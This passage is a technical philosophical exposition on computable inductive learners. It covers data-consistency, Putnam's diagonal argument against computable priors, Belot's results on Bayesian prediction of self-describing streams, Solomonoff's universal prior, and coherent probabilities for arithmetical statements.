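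We can picture the second hypothesis as a walk through a maze. The first observation describes the maze so that a program can check whether a given finite route lies in it. Each later observation gives the walker's whole route so far, coded as a single number. The hypothesis is that the route grows by one junction each time and never leaves the maze. It makes no unique prediction because the walker may have a choice of corridors. A program can refute it with certainty by checking each new route.

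Some mazes, however, have no endless route. Suppose infinitely many corridors lead from the entrance, and corridor k comes to a dead end after k junctions. The walker can pass any finite number of junctions by choosing a large enough k, but cannot keep going forever. The description of this maze therefore contradicts the hypothesis before the walker takes a step.

A data-consistent tester would have to reject the hypothesis as soon as it received such a description. If it also avoided answering "false" forever when the hypothesis is true, its answers would separate the mazes with an endless route from those without one. No hyperarithmetical rule can do this, but an ideal learner with unlimited powers can, which agrees with the earlier proof that data-consistency does not weaken such learners.

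### What follows for Bayesians

Since conditioning ensures data-consistency, these results also apply to Bayesians. Suppose a Bayesian initially gives the truth-stream hypothesis a positive probability p and gives every finite run of data a positive probability. After n correct entries, the probability of the hypothesis is p divided by the initial probability of those n entries. As n grows, that initial probability falls towards p, so the probability of the hypothesis approaches 1. After an incorrect entry, the probability of the hypothesis is 0 forever.

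This Bayesian would therefore be a successful data-consistent tester, but no arithmetical formula could describe its probabilities. A Bayesian program that gives every finite run positive probability must instead initially give the hypothesis probability 0, and conditioning will keep it there. In *Humility and Complexity*, Greco (2025) criticises the principle that no coherent hypothesis should get probability 0, arguing that only logically omniscient agents can follow it. The truth stream is an example, because no Bayesian program can give this hypothesis positive probability, although a much simpler program can test it.

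Kelly and Schulte point out that each of these Bayesians still converges with probability 1 according to its own prior. They leave it to the reader to decide whether to require success on every stream or only with probability 1. Suppes (1998), in *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, considers success on every stream too much to ask. He writes that most statisticians consider a result that holds with probability 1 to be as close to certainty as one can expect in the real world. He thinks Kelly gives no interesting scientific example in which the exceptions matter, and he doubts that there are any.

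His first point is persuasive when the probabilities are physical chances, as in coin tossing, but it is weaker here because the probability is the learner's own. The Bayesian program fails on only one stream, and that failure counts as negligible only because the program assigned the hypothesis probability zero from the start. That assignment doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the hypothesis is true. The Bayesian also can't reply that nobody could do better, because the program with the four rules succeeds on every stream.

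### How many outcomes an observation can have

Suppes's second point, about the lack of scientific examples, is harder to answer. Kelly and Schulte acknowledge that they do not know whether any hypothesis of scientific interest behaves like theirs. They suggest that research on computability in physics might lead to less contrived cases, but note that this research had not yet found predictions as hard to compute as their examples require.

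Their theorem also depends on an observation having infinitely many possible outcomes. Kelly and Schulte worked out how hard a theory's predictions can be to compute for each way a program might test the theory. To verify a theory in the limit, a tester must settle on "true" if and only if the theory is true. To refute it in the limit, the tester must settle on "false" if and only if the theory is false. Deciding it in the limit requires both. For each kind of test that a program can perform on a theory, the table shows what a program can do when asked whether the theory, given some data, predicts a particular observation. A complete theory makes exactly one prediction for every observation. "No guarantee" means that for some theories no arithmetical formula describes the predictions.

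| How a program can test the theory | Complete theory, finitely many outcomes | Any theory, finitely many outcomes | Any theory, infinitely many outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide with certainty | Impossible | Answer yes or no | Confirm every "no" |
| Verify with certainty | Impossible | Confirm every "no" | Confirm every "no" |
| Refute with certainty | Answer yes or no | Confirm every "yes" | No guarantee |
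| Decide in the limit | Answer yes or no | Settle on every "no" in the limit | No guarantee |
| Verify in the limit | Answer yes or no | Settle on every "no" in the limit | No guarantee |
| Refute in the limit | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The two impossible cases assume at least two possible outcomes. No finite amount of data can then establish a complete theory. Kelly and Schulte trace this argument to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. With infinitely many outcomes, there is no guarantee in the last four rows, even for complete theories.

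To see why the number of outcomes matters, take a complete theory about black and white ravens that a program can refute with certainty, and suppose it predicts that the tenth raven is black. We can compute this prediction by listing all colour sequences of length 10, then 11, then 12 and so on, and crossing out those that lead the program to reject the theory. At some length, all the remaining sequences will have a black tenth raven, which gives us the prediction. If some sequences with a white tenth raven remained at every length, then by König's lemma some endless stream with a white tenth raven would also remain, because each sequence has only two possible continuations. The program would never reject the theory on that stream, although the theory is false there.

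The last step fails when there are infinitely many outcomes. For example, a maze with infinitely many corridors, in which corridor k ends after k junctions, has routes of every finite length but no infinite route.

An instrument with a fixed number of digits has only finitely many possible readings. Therefore, if a program can refute a complete theory about such readings with certainty, it could be replaced by one that computes each prediction and compares it with the data. Presenting the truth stream one digit at a time does not avoid this conclusion, because a false entry could then contain a number whose digits never end, and the tester would wait forever for it to end. A program could refute this version of the hypothesis in the limit, but not with certainty.

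The table has no counterpart in the other direction. The hypothesis that only finitely many ravens are white makes no prediction about any unseen raven, so a program can easily determine what it predicts. But by the adversary argument, no learner can settle whether the hypothesis is true.

### More time or more data

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that consistency norms overlook the scientific strategy of "wait and see more". A learner that is not logically omniscient may need more data before it can detect that its earlier data contradict a theory. Whether waiting is good advice depends on what the learner lacks.

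Sometimes a tester needs only more computing time to refute a theory whose predictions cannot be computed. Suppose each observation is 0 or 1, and the hypothesis is that observation x is 0 whenever program x stops when run on its own text. Kelly and Schulte use this example to show that an incomplete theory can have uncomputable predictions even when there are only two possible outcomes. A tester can refute the hypothesis with certainty by running program x whenever observation x is 1, and outputting "false" if the program stops. A data-consistent tester would have to determine immediately whether the program will ever stop. The slower tester needs no further observations, because it can find the contradiction by computing for longer.

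This is true of every hypothesis that a program can refute with certainty, if there are only finitely many outcomes. When some data contradict the hypothesis, a second program can confirm this by running the first on longer and longer continuations of the data until it has rejected every continuation of some length. König's lemma guarantees that this search ends. An agent with an oracle for the halting problem could therefore be data-consistent for any such hypothesis.

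With the truth stream, if the data so far end with a false entry for a sentence with many quantifiers, the program could compute forever on those data without discovering the error. It needs later entries to compare with that one. No single deadline for discovering the error holds for all streams, because the number in an entry may be so large that the next entry to compare comes very late.

Kelly and Schulte suggest, provocatively, that the tester uses future empirical data to answer a logical question about the past, namely whether the earlier data already contradicted the hypothesis. This blurs the line between formal and empirical inquiry. But a clash only shows that something in the record is wrong. If the twin prime conjecture is entered as "true", and a later entry rules out twin primes above some large number, the tester knows that the two entries cannot both be correct, but it does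 not learn which one is wrong. So although the later data settle whether the hypothesis is correct, they may not settle whether the earlier data already contradicted it.

### An ideal for the logically omniscient

A defender of consistency can reply that the norm describes an ideal reasoner, who sees every logical consequence at once. Real people fall short of it in much simpler cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites Christopher Cherniak's estimate that someone with 140 logically independent beliefs would need about 1.4 × 10⁴² checks to make sure they are consistent (2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways 140 claims can be true or false). Yet nobody concludes from this that inconsistent beliefs are fine. On this view, the theorem shows a limitation of programs, and programs should still come as close to the ideal as they can.

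But this advice assumes that a program does its job better the closer it comes to the ideal. On the truth-stream problem, a program that always answers "false" is perfectly data-consistent, and every data-consistent program ends up rejecting the hypothesis forever when it is true. Since only programs that violate data-consistency can succeed, a program should not aim for it on this task.

The defender can still reasonably prefer earlier rejection to later, other things being equal, but cannot reasonably insist on immediate rejection. Any program that refutes the hypothesis with certainty is not data-consistent, so there is some finite run of data with an incorrect entry that it does not reject at once. We can add an instruction to reject that run and all its continuations. The new program still succeeds on every stream and detects one error sooner. We can repeat this forever without reaching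 a program that is data-consistent.

A weaker norm would let a learner keep a hypothesis until it has worked out that the data contradict it. The program with the four rules obeys this norm, but so does a program that never works anything out. The norm therefore needs a further requirement that makes the learner look for contradictions. The goal of convergence provides one, since a tester that must eventually reject every false hypothesis cannot ignore the evidence against it.

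Some Bayesians also want norms that suit agents with limited powers. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild (2026) proves that no program can compute probabilities that are finitely but not countably additive, and concludes that countable additivity is the right norm for such agents. This would rule out Elga's proposed way of avoiding Belot's charge. Lopez-Wild infers which norm applies to a program from what the program cannot do, and the same reasoning counts against requiring data-consistency of a program that tests the truth-stream hypothesis.

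In *Uncomputability* (2004), Kelly extends the goal of convergence to logic and mathematics. He argues that uncomputable problems resemble the problem of induction, and that we should treat work on them as a process that converges to the truth without ever signaling that it has done so. A learner could then be wrong about what follows from its hypothesis, just as it can be wrong about ravens, provided it eventually corrects both errors.

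## What computable Bayesian learners give up

Every Bayesian program gives probability 0 to the truth stream, which no program can compute. Putnam's 1963 argument against Carnap implies that a Bayesian program must also give probability 0 to some computable streams. The argument applies to any computable predictor, meaning a program that uses each finite run of data to assign a probability to each possible next observation.

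### Putnam's diagonal argument

We write 1 for a black raven and 0 for a white one. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg uses a given computable predictor to build a stream one bit at a time. We run the predictor on the bits so far and add a 0 if it gives 1 a probability above ½. Otherwise we add a 1. A program can carry out this procedure, so the stream is computable, but the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above ½.

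Laplace's rule of succession is a simple predictor to try this on. After n bits of which k were 1s, it gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is 1. A Bayesian who starts by treating every bias of a coin as equally likely makes the same predictions.

| Bits so far | Probability of 1 | Next bit | Probability the rule gave that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 (tie) | 1 | 1/2 |
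| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 (tie) | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1010 | 1/2 (tie) | 1 | 1/2 |

The stream alternates forever, but Laplace's rule never learns the pattern. A Bayesian can choose a prior that gives the alternating stream positive probability, but that prior has a different diagonal stream.

The product of the last column is 1/60, which is the probability the rule gives the run 10101. In general, a predictor gives the first n bits of its diagonal stream a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, so it gives the whole stream probability 0. Therefore, no computable prior can give positive probability to every computable stream.

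The recipe requires a program to determine whether a probability is above ½. This is easy with Laplace's fractions, but a program may only be able to approximate a probability ever more closely. If the probability is exactly ½, the program may run forever and never reach an answer. We can avoid this by adding any bit whose probability the program has confirmed to be below 0.6. At least one of the two bits always qualifies, so the stream is still computable and has probability 0.

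Putnam's own version instead continues a simple pattern, such as all 1s, until the predictor gives the next bit of the pattern a probability above ½, and breaks the pattern at that bit. This requires only that a program can detect when the probability is above ½.

Carnap replied that inductive logic need only consider laws of *finite span*, in which each observation depends on a fixed number of observations just before it. He did not think any physicist would take seriously a law like Putnam's example, in which the prime-numbered places are red. Laplace's rule fails even by this standard, because it cannot learn alternation, which is a law of finite span. But a program can learn all exact laws of this kind, and the stream that Putnam's diagonal argument constructs against that program follows no such law. Putnam's argument therefore matters only to someone who wants a learner to find computable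 patterns of every kind.

Putnam thought that scientists escape the diagonal argument because they accept the first proposed theory that fits the data. This method finds any computable pattern that somebody eventually proposes. Sterkenburg, building on earlier criticism by Kelly and others, answers that the method then depends on outside help, since no program can generate a list of proposals that covers every computable stream. A Bayesian with the same help does equally well by giving each proposal a positive probability. The diagonal argument is therefore no reason to prefer another method to a Bayesian one. To find out what a program gives up by being coherent, we have to compare Bayesian programs with other programs.

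### Naming the right program

Suppose first that the learner has to settle on a program that computes the stream, and a Bayesian conjectures whichever program currently has the highest probability. The Bayesian then essentially learns by enumeration, taking the programs in order of initial probability. Belot credits this observation to a 1993 paper by Juhl. Since conditioning ensures data-consistency, no Bayesian program of this kind can learn the class C, although a very simple program can.

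In *Mechanical Learners Pay a Price for Bayesianism* (1988), Daniel Osherson, Michael Stob and Scott Weinstein proved that a computable Bayesian learner fails to identify some sets that another computable learner can identify. Ackerman, Freer and Roy describe the setting in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (2010). The data are random draws from an unknown set whose members some program can list, and the learner has to name such a program. A Bayesian learner must name a program for the set that is most probable given the data so far.

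A Bayesian can reply that she never has to choose a single program, because she can divide her probability among many and still predict the next observation well. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* examines whether this reply succeeds.

### Predicting the next bit

In Belot's setting, some program computes the stream of 0s and 1s, and a predictor must predict each bit before seeing it. The predictor now outputs a single bit instead of a probability, and it may run forever on some data without answering. It learns a stream if it gives a wrong answer or no answer only finitely often.

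A computable learner by enumeration works from a list of streams S₁, S₂, S₃, …, where one program can compute any bit of any stream on the list. It finds the first stream that fits the data and predicts that stream's next bit. It learns the streams on its list and no others. On any other stream, either at some point no stream on the list fits the data and the search never ends, or the learner keeps making wrong predictions and moves to a new candidate after each one.

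Some predictors can do more than computable Bayesian learners. A self-describing binary stream begins with some number k of 0s followed by a 1, and program k computes the whole stream. A simple predictor predicts 0 until the first 1 appears, counts the 0s before it, and then runs program k to predict every later bit. Its only mistake on a self-describing stream is at the first 1.

No computable list contains all the self-describing streams. Given any computable list of streams S₁, S₂, …, let Tₖ be the stream that begins with k 0s and a 1, then differs from S₁ at the next place, from S₂ at the place after that, and so on. A program can compute any bit of Tₖ from k. By the recursion theorem, program k computes Tₖ for some k. This Tₖ is self-describing but differs from every stream on the list, so the learner by enumeration fails on it.

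The same limit applies to every predictor that always answers. Extending each finite run of data with the predictor's own predictions gives a computable list that includes every stream the predictor learns. Such a predictor can also do much worse than a coin toss, because on some self-describing stream its success rate falls below one third infinitely often. For each k, we build a stream in rounds. Each round starts with k 0s and a 1, followed by bits that the predictor gets wrong, until fewer than a third of its predictions so far have been right. By the recursion theorem, there is some k for which program k computes the stream built from k, so that stream is self-describing.

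A learner by enumeration doesn't always answer, so Belot gives another example to show that it too can do no better than chance. The class contains the self-describing streams that never contain 100, and every stream that starts with a finite string without 100 and continues with 0s forever. A program can learn the whole class. To defeat a learner by enumeration, we start with k 0s and a 1. After each 0 we add a 1, and after each 1 we add the opposite of what the learner predicts. If the learner always answers, the resulting stream is self-describing for some k by the recursion theorem, and at least half the predictions are wrong in the long run. If the learner gives no answer at some point, no stream on its list fits the data, so it never answers again on the stream that continues with 0s forever, which is also in the class.

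Belot uses a predictor that Podnieks described in 1975 to answer the objection that the self-describing streams are a trick because each one announces the number of its own program. Podnieks's predictor does not rely on such announcements. After n bits, it considers only programs numbered up to log₂ n and looks for one that reproduces the data and gives a next bit. Each wrong prediction eliminates a program for good, so it makes only about 20 wrong predictions in the first million bits. It may also fail to answer early on, but only finitely often. Its error rate therefore falls to 0 on every computable stream, whereas every predictor that always answers does no better than chance on some of them.

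### A coherent prior that copies any predictor

Belot proves that for every predictor there is a computable prior that leads to the same predictions. Here we take the Bayesian to predict whichever bit is more probable, and to make no prediction if both have probability ½. Bayesian programs are therefore not at a disadvantage in prediction, even though a prior must give a probability after every finite run of data.

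To define the prior, we run the predictor on the data so far. If it outputs 0 after six steps, we give the next 0 a probability of ½ + 10⁻⁷. If it outputs 1 instead, we give the next 0 a probability of ½ − 10⁻⁷. The adjustment is smaller when the predictor takes more steps, and if it never outputs a bit, the probability stays at ½. The prior is computable because we can calculate these probabilities to any accuracy by running the predictor for finitely many steps. It is coherent because the probabilities of the next bit being 0 or 1 add to 1, and we get the probability of a sequence by multiplying the probabilities of its successive bits.

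A Bayesian program can therefore learn every self-describing stream. Another can copy Podnieks's predictor, so that its error rate falls to 0 on every computable stream. This doesn't contradict Putnam's argument. A program that tried to build a diagonal stream against this prior by comparing each probability with ½ could run forever on a probability of exactly ½. The version with 0.6 still works, but it shows only that the Bayesian never becomes confident, which follows from how we defined the prior.

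### Right but never confident

The learner in this construction may predict correctly a million times in a row and still pay barely more than 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the next prediction is right. Its probabilities reflect how long the predictor took to answer, and past success does not raise them. Belot shows that this problem is partly unavoidable.

Suppose a computable prior only assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 to the next bit being 0. We can define a predictor that outputs 0 if this probability is above 0.6, and 1 otherwise. It always makes a prediction, and it is right whenever the Bayesian is right. We already know that a predictor that always makes a prediction cannot learn all the self-describing streams, so the Bayesian cannot learn them all either.

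For an arbitrary computable prior, we need a threshold that no next-bit probability equals, so that a program can always determine which side of it a probability is on. Belot finds one by another diagonal argument. We list all finite runs of data and choose the threshold's digits one at a time, so that it differs from the next-bit probability after each run. We can place the threshold anywhere, for example between 0.5 and 0.51. The predictor that uses this threshold always outputs a prediction, so it fails on some self-describing stream. If the Bayesian learns that stream, the two must disagree infinitely often. They can disagree only when the Bayesian's probability of 0 is between 0.5 and the threshold, so the Bayesian keeps making predictions with less than 51% confidence, however much data it has seen.

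The same proof works for any figure above 50%. Belot also proves that no computable prior can become confident on every self-describing stream, even if we ignore some, but fewer than half, of the observations. A Bayesian who wants her probability for the true next bit to approach 1 can learn only what a predictor that always answers can learn.

This is compatible with the theorem that a Bayesian is certain to converge to the truth, because that theorem is about the probability of one fixed hypothesis, whereas here the learner faces a new question at every step. A Bayesian can reply that hesitation is reasonable for a learner that doesn't know whether its computation will ever finish. This reply is plausible for a single prediction but less convincing after a million correct ones, when an observer who only counted correct predictions would expect the next one to be right.

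### Knowledge that the prior must leave out

The learner also knows that some program computes the stream. The natural way to build this into a prior is to give probability 1 to the set of computable streams. There are only countably many such streams, because there are only countably many programs, so the prior must divide all its probability among individual streams. Belot proves that no learner with a computable prior of this kind can learn every self-describing stream if the prior gives every finite run of data a positive probability.

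The first step is to show that the Bayesian learns every stream to which it gives a positive probability p. As with the truth stream, the initial probability of the data so far falls towards p. The probability of the next bit is the ratio of two successive terms in this sequence, so it approaches 1.

We can now build a self-describing stream on which the Bayesian makes infinitely many wrong predictions. We start with k 0s and a 1, then search through all continuations until we find one after which the Bayesian makes a prediction. The search always ends because the data so far have positive probability, and so must begin some individual stream with positive probability. The Bayesian learns that stream, so it eventually makes a prediction on it. We add the continuation we found, followed by the opposite of the predicted bit, and repeat this forever. By the recursion theorem, the resulting stream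 is self-describing for some k.

A Bayesian program therefore cannot learn all the streams that a simple predictor learns unless its prior gives some probability to the stream's being uncomputable, even though the stream is known to be computable. It is still an open question whether a computable prior that gives no probability to uncomputable streams could have an error rate that falls to 0 on every computable stream. Belot thinks it natural to conjecture that none can.

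A Bayesian might reply that a prior is only a tool for making predictions and need not express everything the learner knows. This makes the second option acceptable but weakens the case for coherence, because the betting and accuracy arguments are about what a learner believes. They give no reason for a predictive tool to obey the probability axioms if its numbers do not represent the learner's beliefs.

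### Solomonoff's universal prior

Bayesian programs do have a strong guarantee when they combine other predictors. Suppose a program can list some priors, and we mix them by giving each a weight. For any run of data, the mixture's probability is at least each prior's probability multiplied by that prior's weight. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, expresses this in terms of *log loss*, which for each observation is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave it. A prior that gives every bit a probability of ½ loses one point per bit. If a prior has a weight of 1/8, the mixture's total loss is at most 3 points above that prior's on any stream, however long.

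A mixture of all computable priors would therefore do almost as well as the best of them. It would also converge on every computable stream, but by Putnam's argument no program can compute it. Ray Solomonoff in 1964 and Leonid Levin a few years later proposed a universal prior that comes closer to being computable and also includes programs that may stop producing output. Fair coin tosses supply the input to a *universal machine*, which can imitate every other machine. The prior probability of a string is the chance that the output begins with it. Each input that produces the string only once its last bit is read contributes 2 to the power of minus its length, so an input of 10 bits contributes about 0.001 and an input of 20 bits about a millionth. Strings that short programs can produce are therefore more probable.

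This prior is not coherent. On some inputs the machine outputs a string and then nothing more, so the probabilities of the string's two continuations can add up to less than the probability of the string. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that the usual betting and accuracy arguments then count against the prior. We can restore coherence by rescaling the probabilities or by treating the end of the output as a third possibility.

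A program can approximate the universal prior from below by trying more and more inputs for longer and longer. But a prediction is the ratio of two such probabilities, and the ratio can rise and fall as the approximations improve. Sterkenburg proves that no program can approximate the predictions from below. If one could, we could build a stream by adding 1s until the program's lower bound on the probability of another 1 exceeded ½, then adding a 0, and repeating. The bound would always exceed ½ eventually, because the universal prior learns every computable stream, including any finite sequence followed by 1s forever. The stream we built would therefore be computable, but the predictions would not converge to the truth on it, which is a contradiction.

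So a program can only produce approximations that converge without ever showing how close they are. Someone who has to predict tomorrow's raven today must decide when to stop approximating. Sterkenburg argues that if a program can make this decision, the result is an ordinary computable predictor with its own diagonal stream, and if no program can, the prediction method is not computable. If we give up computability, the mixture of all computable priors is simpler, coherent, and also converges on every computable stream.

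The universal prior also depends on the choice of universal machine. On one machine, a string of 0s has a shorter program than ten 0s followed by 1s, but on another the reverse is true. Defenders reply that all universal priors come to agree as the data accumulate, because each gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other gives it. Critics also object that no program can compute these priors, and defenders reply that programs can approximate them. Neth argues that the two replies conflict, because computable approximations need not come to agree.

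For example, Ann and Bob both have computable priors. Ann predicts by Laplace's rule, while Bob divides his initial probability equally between Laplace's rule and the alternating stream 1010.... Laplace's rule gives the run 10101 a probability of 1/60, so after those bits Bob's probability for the alternating stream is 60/61, or about 98%. If the alternation continues, his probability approaches 1, while Ann's stays at 0. Every computable prior gives probability 0 to its own diagonal stream, and another computable prior may give that stream positive probability. We could allow only approximations that rule out the same streams, but that would mean making assumptions about the world that the universal prior was meant to avoid.

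These objections count against a universal prior more than against Bayesian learning in general. Subjective Bayesians already hold that a prior expresses a learner's own assumptions and that no prior suits every possible world. Putnam's theorem gives this view precise mathematical support, but the learner must still choose which computable streams to rule out.

In *Testing for Priors*, Lopez-Wild proposes a method for making this choice. The learner writes a program that lists increasingly surprising runs of data, such as long runs of heads from an ordinary-looking coin. The list defines a shrinking series of sets of streams, and a prior is compatible with the list if it gives the nth set a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. Lopez-Wild proves that a compatible computable prior always exists. But a compatible prior may also treat some streams the learner never listed as untypical, and these could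 include its diagonal stream. The method therefore helps a learner express her assumptions but does not ensure that she intended every assumption built into the prior.

### When a program cannot condition

So far, each observation has had only two possible outcomes. A program can then condition by dividing one probability by another, to any accuracy, if the denominator is positive. A measurement such as a length can take any value on a continuous scale, and each exact value may have probability 0, which makes this division impossible.

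In an example based on a construction by Ackerman and colleagues, someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she picks a fraction between 0 and 1 by a method that gives each fraction some chance. If it lands tails, she picks a number between 0 and 1 uniformly at random, which is irrational with probability 1. Given the exact number, the probability of heads is 1 if the number is rational and 0 if it is irrational. A program that reads the number digit by digit can never determine whether it is rational, because both rational and irrational numbers start with any given finite run of digits. Conditioning on more and more digits still converges to the right answer with probability 1, but no program can determine how many digits are enough.

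The conditional probability jumps everywhere in this example, but a conditional probability can be uncomputable even when it varies smoothly with the measured value. Ackerman and colleagues show this by constructing two quantities whose joint probabilities a program can compute, although the probabilities of one given the other encode the solution to the halting problem. So no general program for conditioning can exist, however much time we allow it. Ackerman and colleagues also report that Roy later traced the result of Osherson, Stob and Weinstein to a conditional probability that jumps everywhere, as in the coin example.

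Bayesians can reply that real measurements are rarely exact. Ackerman and colleagues prove that conditioning becomes computable if the measurement contains independent random error whose probability density is bounded and computable. The program can then weight each possible true value by the probability density of the error needed to produce the observed reading. Conditioning is also computable when the data are discrete or when a program can compute suitable conditional densities. These results cover many models that scientists use, so uncomputable conditioning is a smaller practical problem than the limits on prediction, which arise even when each observation has only two possible values.

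### Must a Bayesian program be countably additive?

Computability may also restrict which coherent probabilities a learner can have. De Finetti imagined a lottery in which some whole number is certain to win but each particular number has probability 0. These probabilities are finitely but not countably additive, because the probabilities of the single numbers add up to 0 instead of 1. Lopez-Wild uses this lottery to illustrate his theorem that no program can compute such probabilities.

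In his setting, a program receives information about a set piece by piece and must estimate the set's probability more and more accurately. Suppose the program has learned only that the set contains the numbers from 1 to m. The set may contain all whole numbers, in which case its probability is 1, or only these m numbers, in which case its probability is 0. At some point the program must give an estimate less than ½ away from the right answer, but no estimate is that close to both 0 and 1.

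This result depends on how the program receives the set. If it gets a finite description instead, such as "every number except 3 and 7", it can easily compute a probability of 0 for each finite set and 1 for each set that leaves out only finitely many numbers. These probabilities are finitely but not countably additive.

The difference matters for Elga's reply to Belot's charge of immodesty. A program can compute the probabilities of Elga's learner, which are 2⁻ⁿ for each run of n ravens and always ½ for "only finitely many ravens are white". Lopez-Wild's theorem shows that no program can handle every set of streams in his piecemeal format, but a program limited to hypotheses it can describe in finitely many words can still assign its own convergence a probability below 1, as Elga's learner does.

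## Coherent probabilities for mathematical statements

A learner can also be uncertain about mathematics, where its data are finished computations and proofs. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) imagine a computer whose program we know but whose output we cannot predict. We may not know its input, which could depend on a coin toss we did not see, and then we need an observation. Or we may know the input and only need to think for longer to work out the result, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even.

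A coherent learner cannot be uncertain about what follows from the rules of arithmetic, because it never gives a claim a lower probability than another claim that entails it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from those rules, so the learner must be at least as sure of it as it is of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed this problem by 1950.

How strict coherence is depends on which consequences the learner's probabilities must reflect. The strictest version requires the learner to be certain of every arithmetical truth. A weaker version requires certainty only about theorems, the statements provable from the *Peano axioms*, which are the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A learner is *propositionally coherent* if its probabilities follow the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", which a program can check with truth tables.

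### Certainty about every theorem

If coherence covers everything provable from the Peano axioms, a coherent learner gives probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every statement disprovable from them. A program that could compute such probabilities could estimate any of them to within 0.1, then answer "yes" if the estimate was above ½ and "no" otherwise. It would give an answer for every statement, including "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every disprovable statement.

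No program S can do this. By the recursion theorem, we can write a program D that runs S on the statement "D outputs 0". If S answers "yes", D outputs 1, and if S answers "no", D outputs 0. The axioms prove the result of any finished computation, so the statement is disprovable if S answers "yes" and a theorem if S answers "no". S is wrong in both cases. Logicians therefore call the theorems and the disprovable statements *inseparable*.

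*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that a program cannot even approximate coherent probabilities from below, with estimates that only rise. If it could, it would also have rising estimates for the negation of each statement. Subtracting these from 1 would give upper bounds on the statement's probability, so the program could compute each probability to any accuracy.

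A program can still compute coherent probabilities in the limit. It goes through all statements in a fixed order and accepts each one unless it finds a disproof from the axioms and the statements already accepted. Accepted statements get probability 1 and the others get 0. The program may find a disproof long after accepting a statement and then have to revise its decisions about statements later in the order, but it changes each decision only finitely often. A learner that assigns only the probabilities 0 and 1 cannot learn by conditioning, so Mercier and colleagues average several of these assignments, each of which starts from different assumptions about the observations.

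They still consider these probabilities useless in practice, because the current estimate can be far from the limit and the program gives no bound on the error. The bold learner in the raven problem also has no deadline for converging, but it knows its current conjecture, whereas this program never finishes computing the prior from which it is supposed to start learning.

### Gaifman's condition

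Coherence with the Peano axioms still allows some strange combinations of beliefs. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable, the learner could be certain that some even number is a counterexample and also certain, for each particular even number, that it is not one. These beliefs are coherent because no finite set of them contradicts the axioms.

In 1964, the philosopher and logician Haim Gaifman introduced a condition that excludes such combinations. *Gaifman's condition* requires the probability of "for every n, A(n)" to be the limit of the probabilities of "A(0)", "A(0) and A(1)", "A(0) and A(1) and A(2)", and so on. Likewise, the probability of "there is an n such that A(n)" must be the limit of the probabilities of "A(0)", "A(0) or A(1)", "A(0) or A(1) or A(2)", and so on.

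Gaifman's condition helps a learner generalise. Suppose the ornithologist gives "all ravens are black" a probability of 0.3. Under the condition, her initial probability that the first n ravens are black falls towards 0.3 as n grows. Her confidence in the generalisation therefore approaches 1 as she sees more black ravens, as it did with the truth stream. Without the condition, that initial probability might fall only to 0.6, and her confidence would never exceed 0.3/0.6, or ½, however many black ravens she saw.

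*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) extends the condition to a language that can also describe functions. The probability that two functions are equal must be the limit of the probabilities that they agree on larger and larger finite sets of inputs.

Mercier and colleagues show that the condition follows from the other axioms if every possible world contains only objects that the language can name. This is a natural assumption about a sequence of ravens, where "all ravens are black" means that the first is black, the second is black, and so on. It seems just as natural for whole numbers, since each has a numeral.

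For arithmetic, however, the condition demands too much. Mercier and colleagues prove that a learner that satisfies it, and is coherent with the Peano axioms, must give probability 1 to every true arithmetical statement and 0 to every false one. We can see this by adding quantifiers one at a time:

1. The axioms prove or disprove every checkable fact, so the learner gives each one the right probability, 1 or 0.
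2. If "for every n, A(n)" is a true Π1 statement, every finite conjunction of its instances has probability 1, and so does the statement itself. If it is false, some conjunction includes a false instance and has probability 0, so the limit is 0.
3. The learner is now right about all Π1 statements and their negations. The same reasoning then applies to statements with two quantifiers, then three, and so on.

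Such a learner has no mathematics left to learn. No arithmetical formula can describe its probabilities, because that formula would define arithmetical truth, which is impossible, as we saw when we discussed the truth stream.

Gaifman and Marc Snir, who developed a framework of this kind in 1982, knew about the difficulty. They proposed calling a prior definable if a formula describes its probabilities for simple empirical statements such as "the seventh raven is black", since these probabilities determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues reply that this makes the richer language pointless, because its purpose was to assign usable probabilities to arithmetical statements too.

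### True statements that a learner comes to disbelieve

We could instead apply the idea behind Gaifman's condition only to Π1 statements, and only in the limit. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, a mathematician who checks it for more and more numbers would then give it a probability that approaches 1. A program can easily meet this requirement by giving every Π1 statement a probability of 1 until it finds a counterexample, and 0 afterwards.

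Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that such a learner must be badly wrong about some other statements. *New report*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of their proof, summarises the result. If computable probabilities converge to 1 on every true Π1 statement and have "some plausible coherence properties", then some short true Π2 statements get arbitrarily low probabilities in the limit.

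Three assumptions are enough to prove a result of this kind. First, a program gives every statement a probability at each stage, and each statement's probabilities converge. Second, the limit is 1 for every true Π1 statement. Third, the limiting probabilities of two contradictory statements add up to at most 1, which is a weak form of coherence. The probabilities need not be coherent at any finite stage.

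It follows that every false Π2 statement has a limiting probability of 0. For example, if the twin prime conjecture is false, then for some number k, "there are no twin primes above k" is a true Π1 statement, so its limiting probability is 1. That statement contradicts the conjecture, so the conjecture's limiting probability is 0. We don't need to know k for this argument.

Suppose every true Π2 statement had a limiting probability of at least 0.01. A program could then output "true" whenever the learner's current probability for a Π2 statement was above 0.005, and "false" otherwise. Its outputs would settle on "true" for every true Π2 statement and on "false" for every false one. But no program can do this, so some true Π2 statement must have a limiting probability below 0.01. The same proof works for any positive number in place of 0.01.

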